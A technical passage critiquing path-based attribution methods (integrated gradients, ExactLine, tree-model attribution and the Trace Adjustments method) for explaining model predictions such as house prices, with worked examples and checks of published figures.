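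SyReNN also extends the method to two dimensions. If a trace connects two houses that differ only in area and grade, one calculation can cover the whole rectangle between them. This includes every order of changes and every diagonal or curved route, provided both attributes move only towards their final values. On eight two-dimensional slices of the aircraft network, SyReNN took 10 to 13 seconds to find between 30,000 and 39,000 pieces. An approximate method with 10,000 cells took more than two minutes and left the boundaries between instructions imprecise.

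Sotoudeh and Thakur found that higher dimensions required too much bookkeeping. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists several algorithms that enumerate the pieces over a whole input space, but tracing a route requires only the pieces along it. A more important restriction is that ExactLine requires access to the network's weights and doesn't handle smooth units such as tanh.

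### Sampling error in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients has to average the model's slopes along the line, unlike a trace that changes one attribute at a time. According to Sarpong and Commey, it usually uses 20 to 300 sample points.

The averaging method matters even for the earlier model, 40 × area × grade. Using only the slopes at the comparable (a *left sum* with one point) gives 200 to area and 160 to grade, which is 80 short of the total difference. Averaging the slopes at the two ends (the *trapezoidal rule*) gives 240 and 200, which is exact because this model's slopes change at a constant rate along the line.

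In a ReLU network the slopes are constant within each ExactLine segment, so multiplying them by the distances moved and adding up the results gives the exact credits. Sotoudeh and Thakur used these exact credits to test the sampling method that was then standard. They took three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and explained each test image using a black image as the starting point. Following the original recommendation, they used enough samples for the credits to add up to approximately the right total. The sampled credits still had average relative errors of 24.95%, 24.05% and 45.34% on the three networks.

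This is strong evidence that completeness is a poor check on the individual credits, since errors in opposite directions cancel in the total.

In another test, Sotoudeh and Thakur increased the number of samples until the credits were consistently within 5% of the exact ones:

| Network | Segments on the line | Left sum | Right sum | Trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
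| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples, so they are of little use for judging the hardest cases. They show that an accurate average needs far fewer samples than there are segments. The trapezoidal rule did better than the simpler sums on average for all three networks, although it was less accurate on some images for each network. The official code for integrated gradients has since adopted it.

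The improvement is modest because slopes in a ReLU network change in jumps. When a jump falls between two sample points, the worst error from the trapezoidal rule is half that of a left sum, but both errors shrink only in proportion to the spacing. If the slopes changed smoothly, the trapezoidal error would shrink with the square of the spacing. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest running ExactLine on a set of test cases to see how many samples they need, then using that number from then on, which seems sensible.

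Random sample points are usually worse than evenly spaced ones. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) converts a calculation that samples baselines at random along the line into an evenly spaced sum. For smooth models, the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* instead of 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of samples. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many samples instead of a hundred times.

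Uneven spacing can help as well. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) estimates the error of a left sum as at most about

½ Σ |*g*′(*α*ᵢ)| × (*α*ᵢ₊₁ − *α*ᵢ)²,

where *g* is the slope and the *α*ᵢ are the sample points, and chooses points that make this small. It therefore puts them closer together where the slope changes quickly. The formula relies on smooth changes, however. In a ReLU network *g*′ is zero everywhere except at the bends, so using it literally would suggest that there was no error at all.

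Another way to get the right total is to start from actual differences in output. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that run the model at successive points and divide each change in output among the attributes, using weights that add up to 1. The credits then have the correct total even with very few points. But the weights in its general formula depend only on the slopes, so an attribute with the same value in both houses could receive credit. For a comparison between two houses, the weights should also depend on how much each attribute changes.

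### Models that make the integral easy

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, avoid sampling error by changing the model. Their network, PolyGIN, works on graphs such as molecules. It replaces ReLU with *z* + *θz*², where *θ* is a learned number, so that the output is a polynomial in the inputs. Each block can at most double the degree, so *L* blocks give a degree of at most 2ᴸ, and the slope along a straight line has a degree of at most 2ᴸ − 1.

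Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method, can integrate any polynomial of degree 2*m* − 1 exactly from *m* well-chosen points. PolyGIN therefore needs 2ᴸ⁻¹ points, or four for a network with three blocks. In the simpler model 40 × area × grade, the slopes have degree 1 along the line, so one point is enough. Halfway between the two houses, area is 2.5 and grade is 6. Multiplying each slope there by the change in its feature gives 40 × 6 × 1 = 240 for area and 40 × 2.5 × 2 = 200 for grade.

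Polynomial models would also suit stepwise traces. Nine values determine a polynomial of degree 8, so nine runs along a line would give every value between them. The drawback is that the model has to be built this way from the start. Feng and colleagues report competitive accuracy on graph tasks, but they use only a moderate number of blocks because repeated squaring can make the numbers inside the network very large.

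### Tree models

Many models for tabular data are collections of decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the area is below 2,000 square feet, and returns a fixed number at the end. A *boosted* model adds up the numbers from many trees. Along a route, its output stays constant except for jumps where the route crosses a threshold that changes the total.

Suppose a tree model prices a house at $400,000 below 1,500 square feet, $440,000 from there to 2,100, and $470,000 above that. A trace from 1,200 to 2,200 square feet correctly adds $70,000. But a sloped segment implies that each square foot adds $70, when the model's price changes only at the two thresholds. Just below 2,100 square feet, the segment gives about $463,000 and the model gives $440,000. It would be more accurate to say that passing 1,500 square feet adds $40,000 and passing 2,100 adds another $30,000.

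Zhang and colleagues' method accepts any kind of model, but it requires neighbouring segments to meet, so a fitted trace has to turn each jump in the prediction into a slope. Jumps may also explain some odd-looking adjustments, such as the $44,800 for a twentieth of a mile in the interface example. That adjustment would be quite possible in a tree model with a threshold between 2.34 and 2.39 miles, but surprising in a smooth model.

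Ordinary integrated gradients fails on trees because the slope is either zero or undefined. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) solves this by assigning credit for the jumps in the model's output. When the straight line between two inputs crosses one attribute's threshold, that attribute gets all the credit for that jump. If the line crosses thresholds for several attributes at the same point, the method uses Shapley values to divide the credit among them. It can also explain models that combine trees with neural networks.

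Finding the jumps takes one pass through each tree. The algorithm in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* starts at the top of the tree with the whole line. If both ends of the line fall on the same side of the threshold there, it follows the matching branch. Otherwise it splits the line at the threshold and sends each part down its own branch. It repeats this until every part reaches a final value, then merges the lists of jumps from all the trees. In the worst case it visits every final value in every tree, but a short line usually crosses few thresholds.

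An invented tree shows the steps and a weakness. It predicts $400,000 for houses below 2,000 square feet. For larger houses, it predicts $450,000 if their grade is below 6 and $500,000 otherwise. The comparable has 1,200 square feet and grade 5, and the subject has 2,200 square feet and grade 7. The diagonal crosses the area threshold 80% of the way along, so the algorithm splits it there. The prediction is $400,000 before that point and $500,000 after it, because grade is already above 6 by then. Area therefore gets credit for the whole $100,000 increase and grade gets none, although grade changes the prediction for larger houses by $50,000.

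Grade gets nothing, although the subject would have been worth $50,000 less with grade 5. The line crossed the grade threshold while the house was still too small for grade to matter. On this tree the diagonal therefore gives the same result as changing grade first and area second. Changing area first would give $50,000 to each, and averaging the two orders gives $75,000 to area and $25,000 to grade. Moving all the attributes together does not make the explanation independent of order when the model's output changes in jumps.

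### How far apart the stops can be

ExactLine may find thousands of bends, and a trace with that many steps would be tedious to read. Many of those bends are too slight to matter, so we need to know how much accuracy we lose by drawing a straight line between two distant stops.

For a smooth function, the largest gap between the function and a straight line joining two of its values is at most

(*h*²/8) × the largest size of the second derivative,

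where *h* is the length of the step. The second derivative measures how quickly the slope changes. If it has a constant value *M*, the gap at a distance *u* into the step is ½*Mu*(*h* − *u*). This is largest halfway, where it equals *Mh*²/8.

The function *x*² has a second derivative of 2 everywhere. A single segment from 0 to 4 has a value of 8 at the midpoint, where the function is 4, so the gap is 4. Two equal segments reduce the largest gap to 1, and four reduce it to 0.25. Doubling the number of segments always divides the bound by four.

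For a more realistic case, suppose the price of each additional square foot falls steadily from $100 at 1,200 square feet to $40 at 3,000. The second derivative then has magnitude 60/1,800, or 1/30. The largest gap is $13,500 with one segment, $3,375 with two, and about $840 with four. Four steps would probably be enough for a table of house prices.

Bends and jumps follow different rules, because the second derivative doesn't exist there:

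| Model between two stops | Largest possible gap | Effect of halving the step |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | *h*²/8 × largest second derivative | The bound falls to a quarter |
| Two straight pieces whose rates differ by *r* | *rh*/4 | The bound halves, and the gap disappears if the new stop is on the bend |
| Two flat pieces with a jump of *J* between them | *J* | The bound stays the same for the half that contains the jump |

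In the earlier model, whose rate drops from $100 to $40 at 2,000 square feet, a single step from 1,200 to 3,000 square feet leaves a gap of up to about $26,700. A stop at the bend removes this gap, but many evenly spaced stops could all miss the bend. The positions of the stops therefore matter more than their number when the function has bends or jumps.

Zhang and colleagues did not prove a guarantee of faithfulness for their traces, citing the complexity of the model's surface, but they suggest the theory of piecewise-linear approximation as a starting point. The bound above would supply part of such a guarantee. A fitted trace also has errors at the stops themselves, which can be measured by running the model there, leaving aside any residual carried over from the sale price. If the largest error at the stops is *e*, the largest error anywhere is at most *e* plus the bound for the gap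 between stops. That bound depends on the largest second derivative, which is difficult to find because a finite number of runs can always miss a sharp curve.

Streeter and Dillon (2022), in *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series*, provide a way to get guaranteed bounds from the model's formula. Their algorithm, AutoBound, breaks a function into elementary operations, works out the range of every intermediate result over an interval, and combines known bounds for the individual operations. For exp(*x*²) between −0.5 and 0.5, starting from *x* = 0.2, it finds that the function always lies within

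1.0408 + 0.41632(*x* − 0.2) + [0.81728, 1.5382] × (*x* − 0.2)².

The square brackets contain the lowest and highest possible values of the last coefficient. At *x* = 0.5, the function must therefore lie between 1.239 and 1.304, and its true value is 1.284.

We could use such bounds to check each step of a trace. A step is accurate enough if the straight line between its two stops stays within, say, $5,000 of both bounds. Otherwise, we split the step and check again. Streeter and Dillon describe the same kind of splitting for computing guaranteed bounds on integrals, which could also certify integrated gradients.

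AutoBound takes too much time and memory for functions with many inputs, but a route has only one input, the fraction of the way from the comparable to the subject. AutoBound also handles some smooth units that ExactLine does not. The main uncertainty is how tight the bounds would be for a deep network. They tend to widen as the algorithm combines more operations, and Streeter and Dillon demonstrate guaranteed integration only on the exponential function from 0 to 1. Even there, the midpoint of the bounds was orders of magnitude closer to the true integral than their width suggested. Guaranteed bounds could therefore require many more splits than a readable trace needs.

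## Fitting a short, readable path and what readability costs

A readable trace can't include a stop at every bend in the model, so the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues call Trace Adjustments uses an optimiser to select the stops. The optimiser draws a separate chain of straight segments from each comparable to the subject, then moves the joints until the chain stays close to the model's outputs and scores well on four measures of readability.

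### Joining the segments

Segment *t* runs from stop *x*ₜ₋₁ to stop *x*ₜ. Between them, the explanation's value for an input *x* is

*v*(*x*) = *w*ₜ · *x* + *b*ₜ,

where *w*ₜ is a list of rates with one entry per attribute and *b*ₜ is a constant. The dot means that we multiply each attribute by its rate and add up the results. The comparable and the subject are the two ends of the chain, and the optimiser can put the other stops anywhere.

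Two neighbouring segments share a stop and must give it the same value, since otherwise the price would jump there without any change in the house. So

*w*ₜ · *x*ₜ + *b*ₜ = *w*ₜ₊₁ · *x*ₜ + *b*ₜ₊₁,

and rearranging gives

*b*ₜ₊₁ = *b*ₜ + (*w*ₜ − *w*ₜ₊₁) · *x*ₜ.

Given the rates and the stops, the first constant determines all the others. In the invented model, the rate drops from $100 to $40 per square foot at 2,000 square feet. The comparable has 1,200 square feet and a price of $400,000, so the first constant is 400,000 − 100 × 1,200 = 280,000. The second is 280,000 + (100 − 40) × 2,000 = 400,000. For a subject of 3,000 square feet, the second segment gives 40 × 3,000 + 400,000 = $520,000, which matches the model.

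The paper gives this rule in two forms that disagree. The form that sums all the corrections since the first segment is right. The one-step form uses the stop at the far end of the new segment instead of the stop it shares with the previous segment. In the example, that would make the second constant 460,000, and the price would jump from $480,000 to $540,000 at 2,000 square feet. This is probably a misprint, but it matters to anyone implementing the method from the paper.

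The printed test assigns an input to a segment by checking whether it lies between two stops, which works for a single attribute that rises on the way to the subject. If we apply it to each attribute separately, it fails whenever an attribute falls or stays the same during a step. Labelling each point by how far along the path it lies avoids both problems.

The constants cancel out of the adjustments. The adjustment for step *t* is *w*ₜ · (*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁), so if a step changes only floor area, the adjustment is the rate for floor area times the change in area. The other five rates on that segment don't affect what the screen shows. With six attributes and three segments, the optimiser sets 18 rates, 12 coordinates for the two free stops and one constant. These 31 numbers produce three adjustments, so interpreting most of the rates individually would be a mistake.

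Zhang and colleagues start these numbers at small random values and improve them by gradient descent, which works out how a small change in each number would affect the total penalty and shifts the number in the direction that lowers it. They use Adam, a standard version that sizes the shift separately for each number, with an initial learning rate of 0.8, which is quite high. Adam's first shift is about as large as the learning rate, so on standardised attributes a stop could move by 0.8 standard deviations in one step, while the whole journey from the $600,000 comparable to the subject is only 1.85 in the invented units used earlier. The rates also multiply the stops, so there may be several traces that no small change would improve, and the random start could decide which one the reader sees. It seems wise to run the fit several times on the same pair of houses and check that the traces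 agree.

### The five penalties

Let *d*ₜᵢ be the change in attribute *i* during step *t*, *d*ₜ the list of all these changes, and *a*ₜ the adjustment for the step. The optimiser minimises a weighted sum of five penalties:

- **Faithfulness:** |*v*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)|, the gap between the explanation's value and the model's output.
- **Sparsity:** Σₜ Σᵢ |*d*ₜᵢ|, the total distance that the attributes travel. The aim is to have fewer attributes change between one stop and the next.
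- **Disjointness:** maxᵢ (number of steps in which |*d*ₜᵢ| > *δ*), the count for whichever attribute changes most often, ignoring changes below a threshold *δ*. The aim is for each attribute to change only once.
- **Monotonicity:** Σₜ [max(0, −*d*ₜ*d*ₜ₋₁) + max(0, −*a*ₜ*a*ₜ₋₁)], which is positive when an attribute or the price reverses direction from one step to the next.
- **Evenness:** Σₜ (*a*ₜ − *ā*)², where *ā* is the average adjustment. It is lowest when every step changes the price by the same amount.

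Each penalty has a weight *λ*. The aims are reasonable, but the formulas for the four readability penalties don't always favor the properties their names suggest.

### Sparsity and disjointness

If an attribute only ever moves towards its final value, its steps add up to the difference between the two houses on that attribute. The sparsity penalty is therefore the same for every path that never backtracks. The $600,000 comparable differs from the subject by 0.30 in floor area, 1.54 in condition and 0.01 in distance from downtown. The penalty is 1.85 whether these three attributes change in one jump, one at a time, or all together in each of thirty small steps, although the thirty-step path gives the reader 90 changes to look at. If condition overshoots by one point and comes back, the penalty rises by 3.08.

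So this term penalizes detours, not the number of attributes changed. Sums of absolute values have a reputation for producing short explanations because in regression they push many coefficients to exactly zero. They can do that because nothing fixes the coefficients' total. On a path, the endpoints fix the total change in every attribute, so the sum can't get any smaller once the path stops backtracking.

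The term can still shorten a trace in practice. The optimiser starts from random numbers, so its first paths probably change every attribute, including those the two houses share. Any change to a shared attribute is a detour, and eliminating it takes an adjustment out of the table.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) limits the length of an explanation directly. It explains a single prediction with a linear formula that can have at most *k* non-zero terms and must reproduce the model's output for that input exactly. In the paper's example, a model sets a loan's interest rate at 8%. With a limit of two terms, the formula attributes −3 points to the applicant's low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history. In tests of two older methods, LIME kept to the limit but did not match the model's output for the case it was explaining, and MAPLE consistently exceeded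 the limit. A trace could also be required to stay within a maximum number of steps and to have adjustments that add up to the actual change in the model's output. Trace Adjustments only encourages these through penalties.

The disjointness term does count changes, but gradient descent can't use a count. Nudging a stop slightly leaves the number of changes the same unless one of them happens to cross the threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is to replace the yes-or-no test with a smooth curve such as

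1 / (1 + exp(−(|*d*ₜᵢ| − *δ*)/*h*)).

With *δ* = 0.05 and *h* = 0.01, a change of 0.04 counts as 0.27 and a change of 0.06 counts as 0.73, so the optimiser can lower the count by shrinking either one. A change of 0.3 counts as almost exactly 1 and has practically no gradient, so *h* would have to start larger. Zhang and colleagues found that the weight on disjointness affected their traces, so their program presumably uses something similar. The paper does not describe it, and its public listing has no link to code.

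Even a well-behaved version of this count would have gaps. Because the formula takes the maximum, a trace in which one attribute changes twice has the same penalty as one in which all six attributes change twice. An attribute that moves 0.30 in seven equal steps counts as never changing if *δ* is 0.05. If the two houses differ, a single jump that changes every attribute at once gets the best possible score, because each attribute changes only once.

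Disjointness also conflicts with the main reason for tracing, because a trace that fully obeys it can't show a bend within any single attribute. The extra stop at 2,000 square feet makes the invented trace accurate, but floor area then changes twice. If area can change only once, the best option is a flat rate of about $67 per square foot from 1,200 to 3,000, which is right at both ends but too low in between.

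### Monotonicity and evenness

In the earlier additive example, a larger floor area adds $30,000 and greater age subtracts $20,000. If each attribute has its own step, the price must reverse direction once, whichever step comes first. With more attributes, putting all the increases before all the decreases still leaves one reversal.

Zhang and colleagues' published screens show how common this is. The table lists the adjustments for the first comparable on six of these screens, in step order. Adjustments for houses are in thousands of dollars.

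| Screen | Adjustments | Sum | Change in the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, tutorial | −76.8, +2.8, +44.8 | −29.2 | −49.8 |
| House, practice | −11.3, −17.6, +8.0 | −20.9 | −3.6 |
| House, main session | −21.6, −2.3, −131.5 | −155.4 | −120.0 |
| Energy use (kWh) | −0.07, −0.15, +0.46 | +0.24 | +0.3 |
| Drug concentration (µM) | −2.5, −9.9, +2.5 | −9.9 | −4.6 |
| Crop yield (thousand tonnes) | −1.1, +0.5, +0.8 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

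Five of the six traces mix increases and decreases, and each of those five reverses direction exactly once. No other order of steps would have fewer reversals unless the attributes interact strongly.

The monotonicity penalty multiplies the sizes of the two adjustments on either side of a reversal. In the tutorial trace it is 76.8 × 2.8 = 215. Swapping the last two steps would raise it to 76.8 × 44.8 = 3,441 if the adjustments stayed the same. The penalty therefore favours putting a trivial adjustment between two large ones that point in opposite directions, which doesn't obviously help a reader. A $0 adjustment there would remove the penalty, since the formula compares only neighbouring steps. The attribute part of the penalty mostly duplicates the sparsity term, which already penalises backtracking.

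Evenness has a similar difficulty. In an additive model, each attribute's adjustment is the same in any order, so reordering the steps can't make them more even. The evenness score can improve only if we split a large adjustment over several steps, which violates disjointness, or combine several attributes into one step.

We can work out when bundling helps. With a fixed total and a fixed number of steps, minimising unevenness is the same as minimising the sum of the squared adjustments. Moving adjustments *a* and *b* into a single step and leaving the other step empty changes that sum by

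(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*.

This is positive if both adjustments have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. Favoring evenness therefore keeps two increases separate but combines an increase with a decrease. In the additive example, separate steps of +$30,000 and −$20,000 have an unevenness of 1,250 in squared thousands of dollars, compared with 50 for a step of +$10,000 followed by an empty step.

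The bundled step also has no reversal, and its sparsity, disjointness and faithfulness are as good as those of the separate steps. So under the objective as printed, a single step of +$10,000 scores better, even though the reader can't see from it that the two attributes have opposite effects. The published traces don't bundle attributes this way. Either the optimiser stops before it reaches the best score, or the program has a rule that the formulas leave out.

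When attributes interact, the penalty on uneven steps can determine which one looks more important, and that is a poor basis for ranking them. In the model 40 × area × grade, changing area first gives adjustments of 200 for area and 240 for grade, while changing grade first gives 160 for grade and 280 for area. The penalty favours changing area first because those adjustments are more even, so grade looks more important.

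### Penalties that change the numbers

Monotonicity and evenness apply to the fitted values, so the optimiser can reduce them by misstating the adjustments. Suppose two attributes really add $60,000 and $20,000, each in its own step. The fit could move an amount *s* from the first adjustment to the second. The total stays right, the value at the middle stop is wrong by *s*, and the unevenness falls from 40²/2 to (40 − 2*s*)²/2, with prices in thousands of dollars. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the sum

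*s* + (40 − 2*s*)²/2

is lowest at *s* = 19.75. The explanation then shows +$40,250 and +$39,750, and the reader would conclude that the two attributes matter equally.

If we measure prices in hundreds of thousands of dollars instead, the same weights leave the adjustments at exactly $60,000 and $20,000. Faithfulness is in units of price but evenness is in units of price squared, so changing the scale changes their balance. The other penalties have different units from these two. A weight of 10 on sparsity and 1 on evenness therefore doesn't mean that sparsity is ten times as important, and the weights can't be reused without the same scaling.

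A simple way to prevent this is to compute the penalties from the model's own outputs at the stops instead of the fitted values. The penalties could then influence where the stops go but not the model's values there. If the trace were uneven, the optimiser would search for better stops, and if it found none, the table would correctly show uneven adjustments.

### Attributes with no values in between

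The fit treats each attribute as a number that can change gradually. In the salary data that Zhang and colleagues use, only one of the six attributes, years of experience, is like this. The others are country (61 options), job title (33), organisation size (8), education level (8) and work mode (3). Organisation size and education level have a natural order, but country does not, so no value lies halfway between France and Singapore.

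The paper does not explain how the fit represents these categories, and the choice affects the penalties. If each country has a number, a move from country 5 to country 50 is nine times as long as a move from 5 to 10, only because of the numbering. A path could also stop at a country in the middle of the list that has nothing to do with either person. The common alternative is to give each country its own yes-or-no column. All moves between countries then have the same length, but each one changes two columns, and a stop could be 50% France and 50% Singapore. The 61 columns would also have to count as one attribute for disjointness.

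On the published screens, every stop has a real category. For example, the drug-sensitivity trace changes the tissue type from stomach to soft tissue in one step, then changes how the cells grow, then the growth medium. The program must therefore either restrict the stops or round them to real categories.

When a step switches one category for another, running the model before and after the switch gives the exact adjustment. A fitted line is unnecessary because there are no values in between for it to describe. All three steps of the drug trace are switches, so four runs of the model would have been enough. The fitted adjustments add up to −9.9 µM, more than twice the actual change of −4.6 µM in the model's output.

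### What the sensitivity analysis found

Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by fixing the weight on faithfulness at 1 and varying the others on the house-price data. They measured unfaithfulness, the number of adjustments in the trace, the number of reversals, and the variance of the adjustments.

| Penalty | Effect of a larger weight on readability | Effect on unfaithfulness | Chosen weight |
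|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Fewer adjustments, with slow gains beyond 10 | Rises | 10 |
| Disjointness | Fewer adjustments | Rises, sharply beyond 10 | 10 |
| Monotonicity | Practically no change in reversals | Rises | 1 |
| Evenness | Much more even at 1, with little gain after that | Rises | 1 |

It is tempting to take the column of rises as evidence that readable explanations are less faithful. But we would expect it for almost any penalty and any model. Suppose the best trace at weight *λ* has unfaithfulness *F* and penalty *P*, and the best trace at a larger weight *λ*′ has *F*′ and *P*′. Since each trace is the best one at its own weight,

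*F* + *λP* ≤ *F*′ + *λP*′ and *F*′ + *λ*′*P*′ ≤ *F* + *λ*′*P*.

Adding the two inequalities gives (*λ*′ − *λ*)(*P*′ − *P*) ≤ 0, so the penalty can't have risen. The first inequality then shows that *F*′ is at least as large as *F*. This assumes the optimiser finds the best trace and no other readability penalty is active. If others are active, the guarantee applies to the sum of unfaithfulness and those penalties.

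The steepness of the curves is more informative. Zhang and colleagues found that, for this model, a small loss of faithfulness sometimes improves readability a lot. We would also expect the sharp rise for disjointness if some attributes have bends that a single step can't follow.

The monotonicity result is the odd one, because unfaithfulness rose with no gain in readability. The plot's caption describes a decrease in reversals, but the main text treats the change as negligible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attributes may already be quite monotonic. Another explanation is that the sparsity term had already removed most backtracking in the attributes, while reversals in the price were unavoidable because some attributes raise it and others lower it. Either way, there seems to be little reason not to set the penalty's weight to zero.

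Zhang and colleagues chose each penalty's weight separately, at the point where its curve flattens or unfaithfulness starts to rise. This can miss overlaps between penalties, such as that between sparsity and monotonicity. They also ran this analysis only on house prices, where all six attributes are numbers, so the chosen weights may not suit the salary data.

### Faithfulness, reading effort and computation

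It helps to consider the costs of a short trace separately, because some of them are avoidable.

Running the model at each stop makes every adjustment exact without lengthening the table, so the explanation can stay readable without losing faithfulness at the stops. Fitted adjustments are sometimes close to the model's actual change, as in the energy and crop traces, but a reader can't tell when they are.

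What a short trace does lose is accuracy between the stops, and the only cure for that is another stop.

That extra stop adds to the reading effort. Each step on the expanded screen has two columns, one for attribute values and one for adjustments. With six attributes, a three-step trace has 36 cells, and four comparables with such traces have 144. Zhang and colleagues hide the steps until the reader clicks a button, which reduces clutter without removing anything. The number of adjustments is only a rough measure of effort, since it doesn't reflect how many cells repeat what the previous column showed.

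Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people can handle at most four or five variables when they have to consider how the variables interact. Readers may be able to handle a few more in a trace, because they can take its steps one at a time. If two houses differ in many attributes, we could give the largest adjustments their own steps and combine the rest in a final step. The total would remain exact, and the reader would lose only some detail. However, a small combined adjustment could hide large ones that cancel out, so the final step should include only attributes whose individual effects are small.

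Trace Adjustments has to train a new chain for every pair of comparable and subject. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with 192 processor cores, but their description of the implementation doesn't include the time per trace. If each attribute must change exactly once, a search would be simpler than training, because each stop can only combine attribute values from the two houses, and only the order is left to choose. Three differing attributes have six possible orders and require eight runs of the model. All six attributes would require 64 runs, which is still manageable. The program can calculate each order's reversals and unevenness from the model's actual outputs, and would use them to choose between traces that are all exact at their stops.

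Koriche and colleagues compare an exact solver, which can prove that it has found the best formula within the length limit, with a faster method called iterative hard thresholding. This method repeatedly improves the rates, keeps only the permitted number of them, and corrects the formula so that it still matches the model's output. The exact solver proved its formula was the best within seconds on small and medium data sets, but could not do so on the largest. Iterative hard thresholding was by far the fastest explainer in their tests, and the quality of the explanations rarely differed by more than a few hundredths, so explanations with a firm length limit don't have to be slow to compute.

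Requiring the model itself to be simple can also add computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular data sets and finds that models built to be as sparse as possible take significantly longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax". The developer trains such a model once, whereas Trace Adjustments has to train again for every explanation.

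### Whether accuracy and interpretability conflict

Zhang and colleagues present the choice of weights as part of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In their diagram of accuracy against interpretability, plain comparables are the most interpretable and stepwise traces the most accurate, though they note in the caption that the positions are illustrative.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) reproduces a similar diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and labels it "a fictional depiction". The paper calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, and argues that the diagram's smooth curve is atypical of problems with meaningful features. Developers who can understand a model can find its mistakes, so interpretability may improve accuracy.

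Zhang and colleagues cite the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) for the trade-off, but the survey is more cautious than the diagram. It accepts that a more complex model is not necessarily more accurate, and expects a trade-off when better performance requires more complexity. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the question as contentious, and reports the view that the trade-off seldom shows up in practice in large part because there is no objective measure of interpretability.

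The empirical results are mixed, but mostly show that readable models lose little accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate than decision trees and lists by a limited margin. Another study it reviews found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in public-policy settings. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents KernelICL, which makes every prediction a weighted average of the known labels of training examples, with weights that anyone can inspect. It reached 82.88% accuracy across 55 data sets, within 0.2% of the black-box model it was built from. A weighted average over hundreds of examples would still be tedious to read, however, and the paper treats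 the number of examples that carry weight as a separate trade-off with accuracy.

This distinction between being understandable and being short resolves much of the disagreement. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but says there is "almost always" one between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. The sensitivity analysis for Trace Adjustments mostly concerns the length and shape of a trace, so its results fit this position.

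The debate is also mainly about whether a simple model can predict the world as well as a complex one. Trace Adjustments approximates the existing model without changing it, so the risk is that the approximation is unfaithful to that model.

A three-step trace can be exactly faithful on the four inputs it covers, however complicated the model is, because it only has to give four correct numbers. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and shows that any explanation simpler than the model must contain some error. That theorem applies to explanations that must stand in for the model on every input, so it doesn't rule out an exact trace.

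Much therefore depends on which inputs an explanation has to cover. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a simple model that closely matches the black box on a chosen region. It first finds the models that come close to the lowest possible error on that region, then favors the simpler ones. This order suits a trace better than a weighted sum does. We could set a tolerance of, say, $5,000 for the gap between stops and look for the shortest trace that meets it. The reader would then know how large the error could be, which they can't tell from weights of 10, 10, 1 and 1.

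Zhang and colleagues accepted a loss of predictive accuracy before they fitted any trace. They limited the house-price model to six attributes to make its explanations easier to read, and reduced latitude and longitude to a single distance from downtown. The model therefore treats two houses ten miles from downtown as having the same location, even if they are on opposite sides of the city. They don't report the accuracy of a model using all the available attributes, so the size of the loss is unknown.

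Replacing the model with a simpler one might achieve more than penalising the trace. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that when outcomes are noisy, many different models predict about equally well and some of them are likely to be simple, but that this may be less true when there is little noise. The house and salary models in *Comparables XAI* leave 22% and 32% of the variation in their data unexplained, so a simple model may well be enough for those two datasets. The energy and crop models leave only 5% and 2% unexplained. If an additive model predicted house prices as well as the current one, the choice of path would matter much less.

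## Measuring and comparing paths

Anyone who can run the model can check a trace. The first check takes two runs, one on the subject and one on the comparable. If the adjustments are exact, their sum must equal the model's output at the subject minus its output at the comparable, because the intermediate values cancel.

Software for path attribution already offers this check. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the documentation page for a widely used attribution tool, describes a convergence delta, which the tool returns only on request. The delta is the gap between the sum of the credits and the actual difference in the model's output. The page describes it only as something that "may serve as a proxy of correctness", and that caution is justified. Although a large delta proves that something is wrong, a small one is weak evidence that the credits are right, since Sotoudeh and Thakur's sampled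 credits were quite inaccurate despite adding up to roughly the right total.

### The check on the published screens

Zhang and colleagues print several example screens that show every adjustment and the model's predictions for both ends of the trace, which is all the information needed for the check. House figures below are in thousands of dollars and crop figures in thousands of tonnes. The last column is the largest gap that rounding on the screen could produce alone.

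| Trace | Sum of adjustments | Model's difference | Gap | Possible rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, tutorial, comparable 1 | −29.2 | −49.8 | +20.6 | 0.25 |
| House, tutorial, comparable 2 | −47.7 | −125.4 | +77.7 | 0.25 |
| House, practice | −20.9 | −3.6 | −17.3 | 0.25 |
| House, main session, comparable 1 | −155.4 | −120.0 | −35.4 | 0.25 |
| House, main session, comparable 2 | −71.8 | −48.0 | −23.8 | 0.25 |
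| Energy use (kWh), comparable 1 | +0.24 | +0.3 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Energy use (kWh), comparable 2 | +2.20 | +2.1 | +0.10 | 0.12 |
| Drug concentration (µM) | −9.9 | −4.6 | −5.3 | 0.25 |
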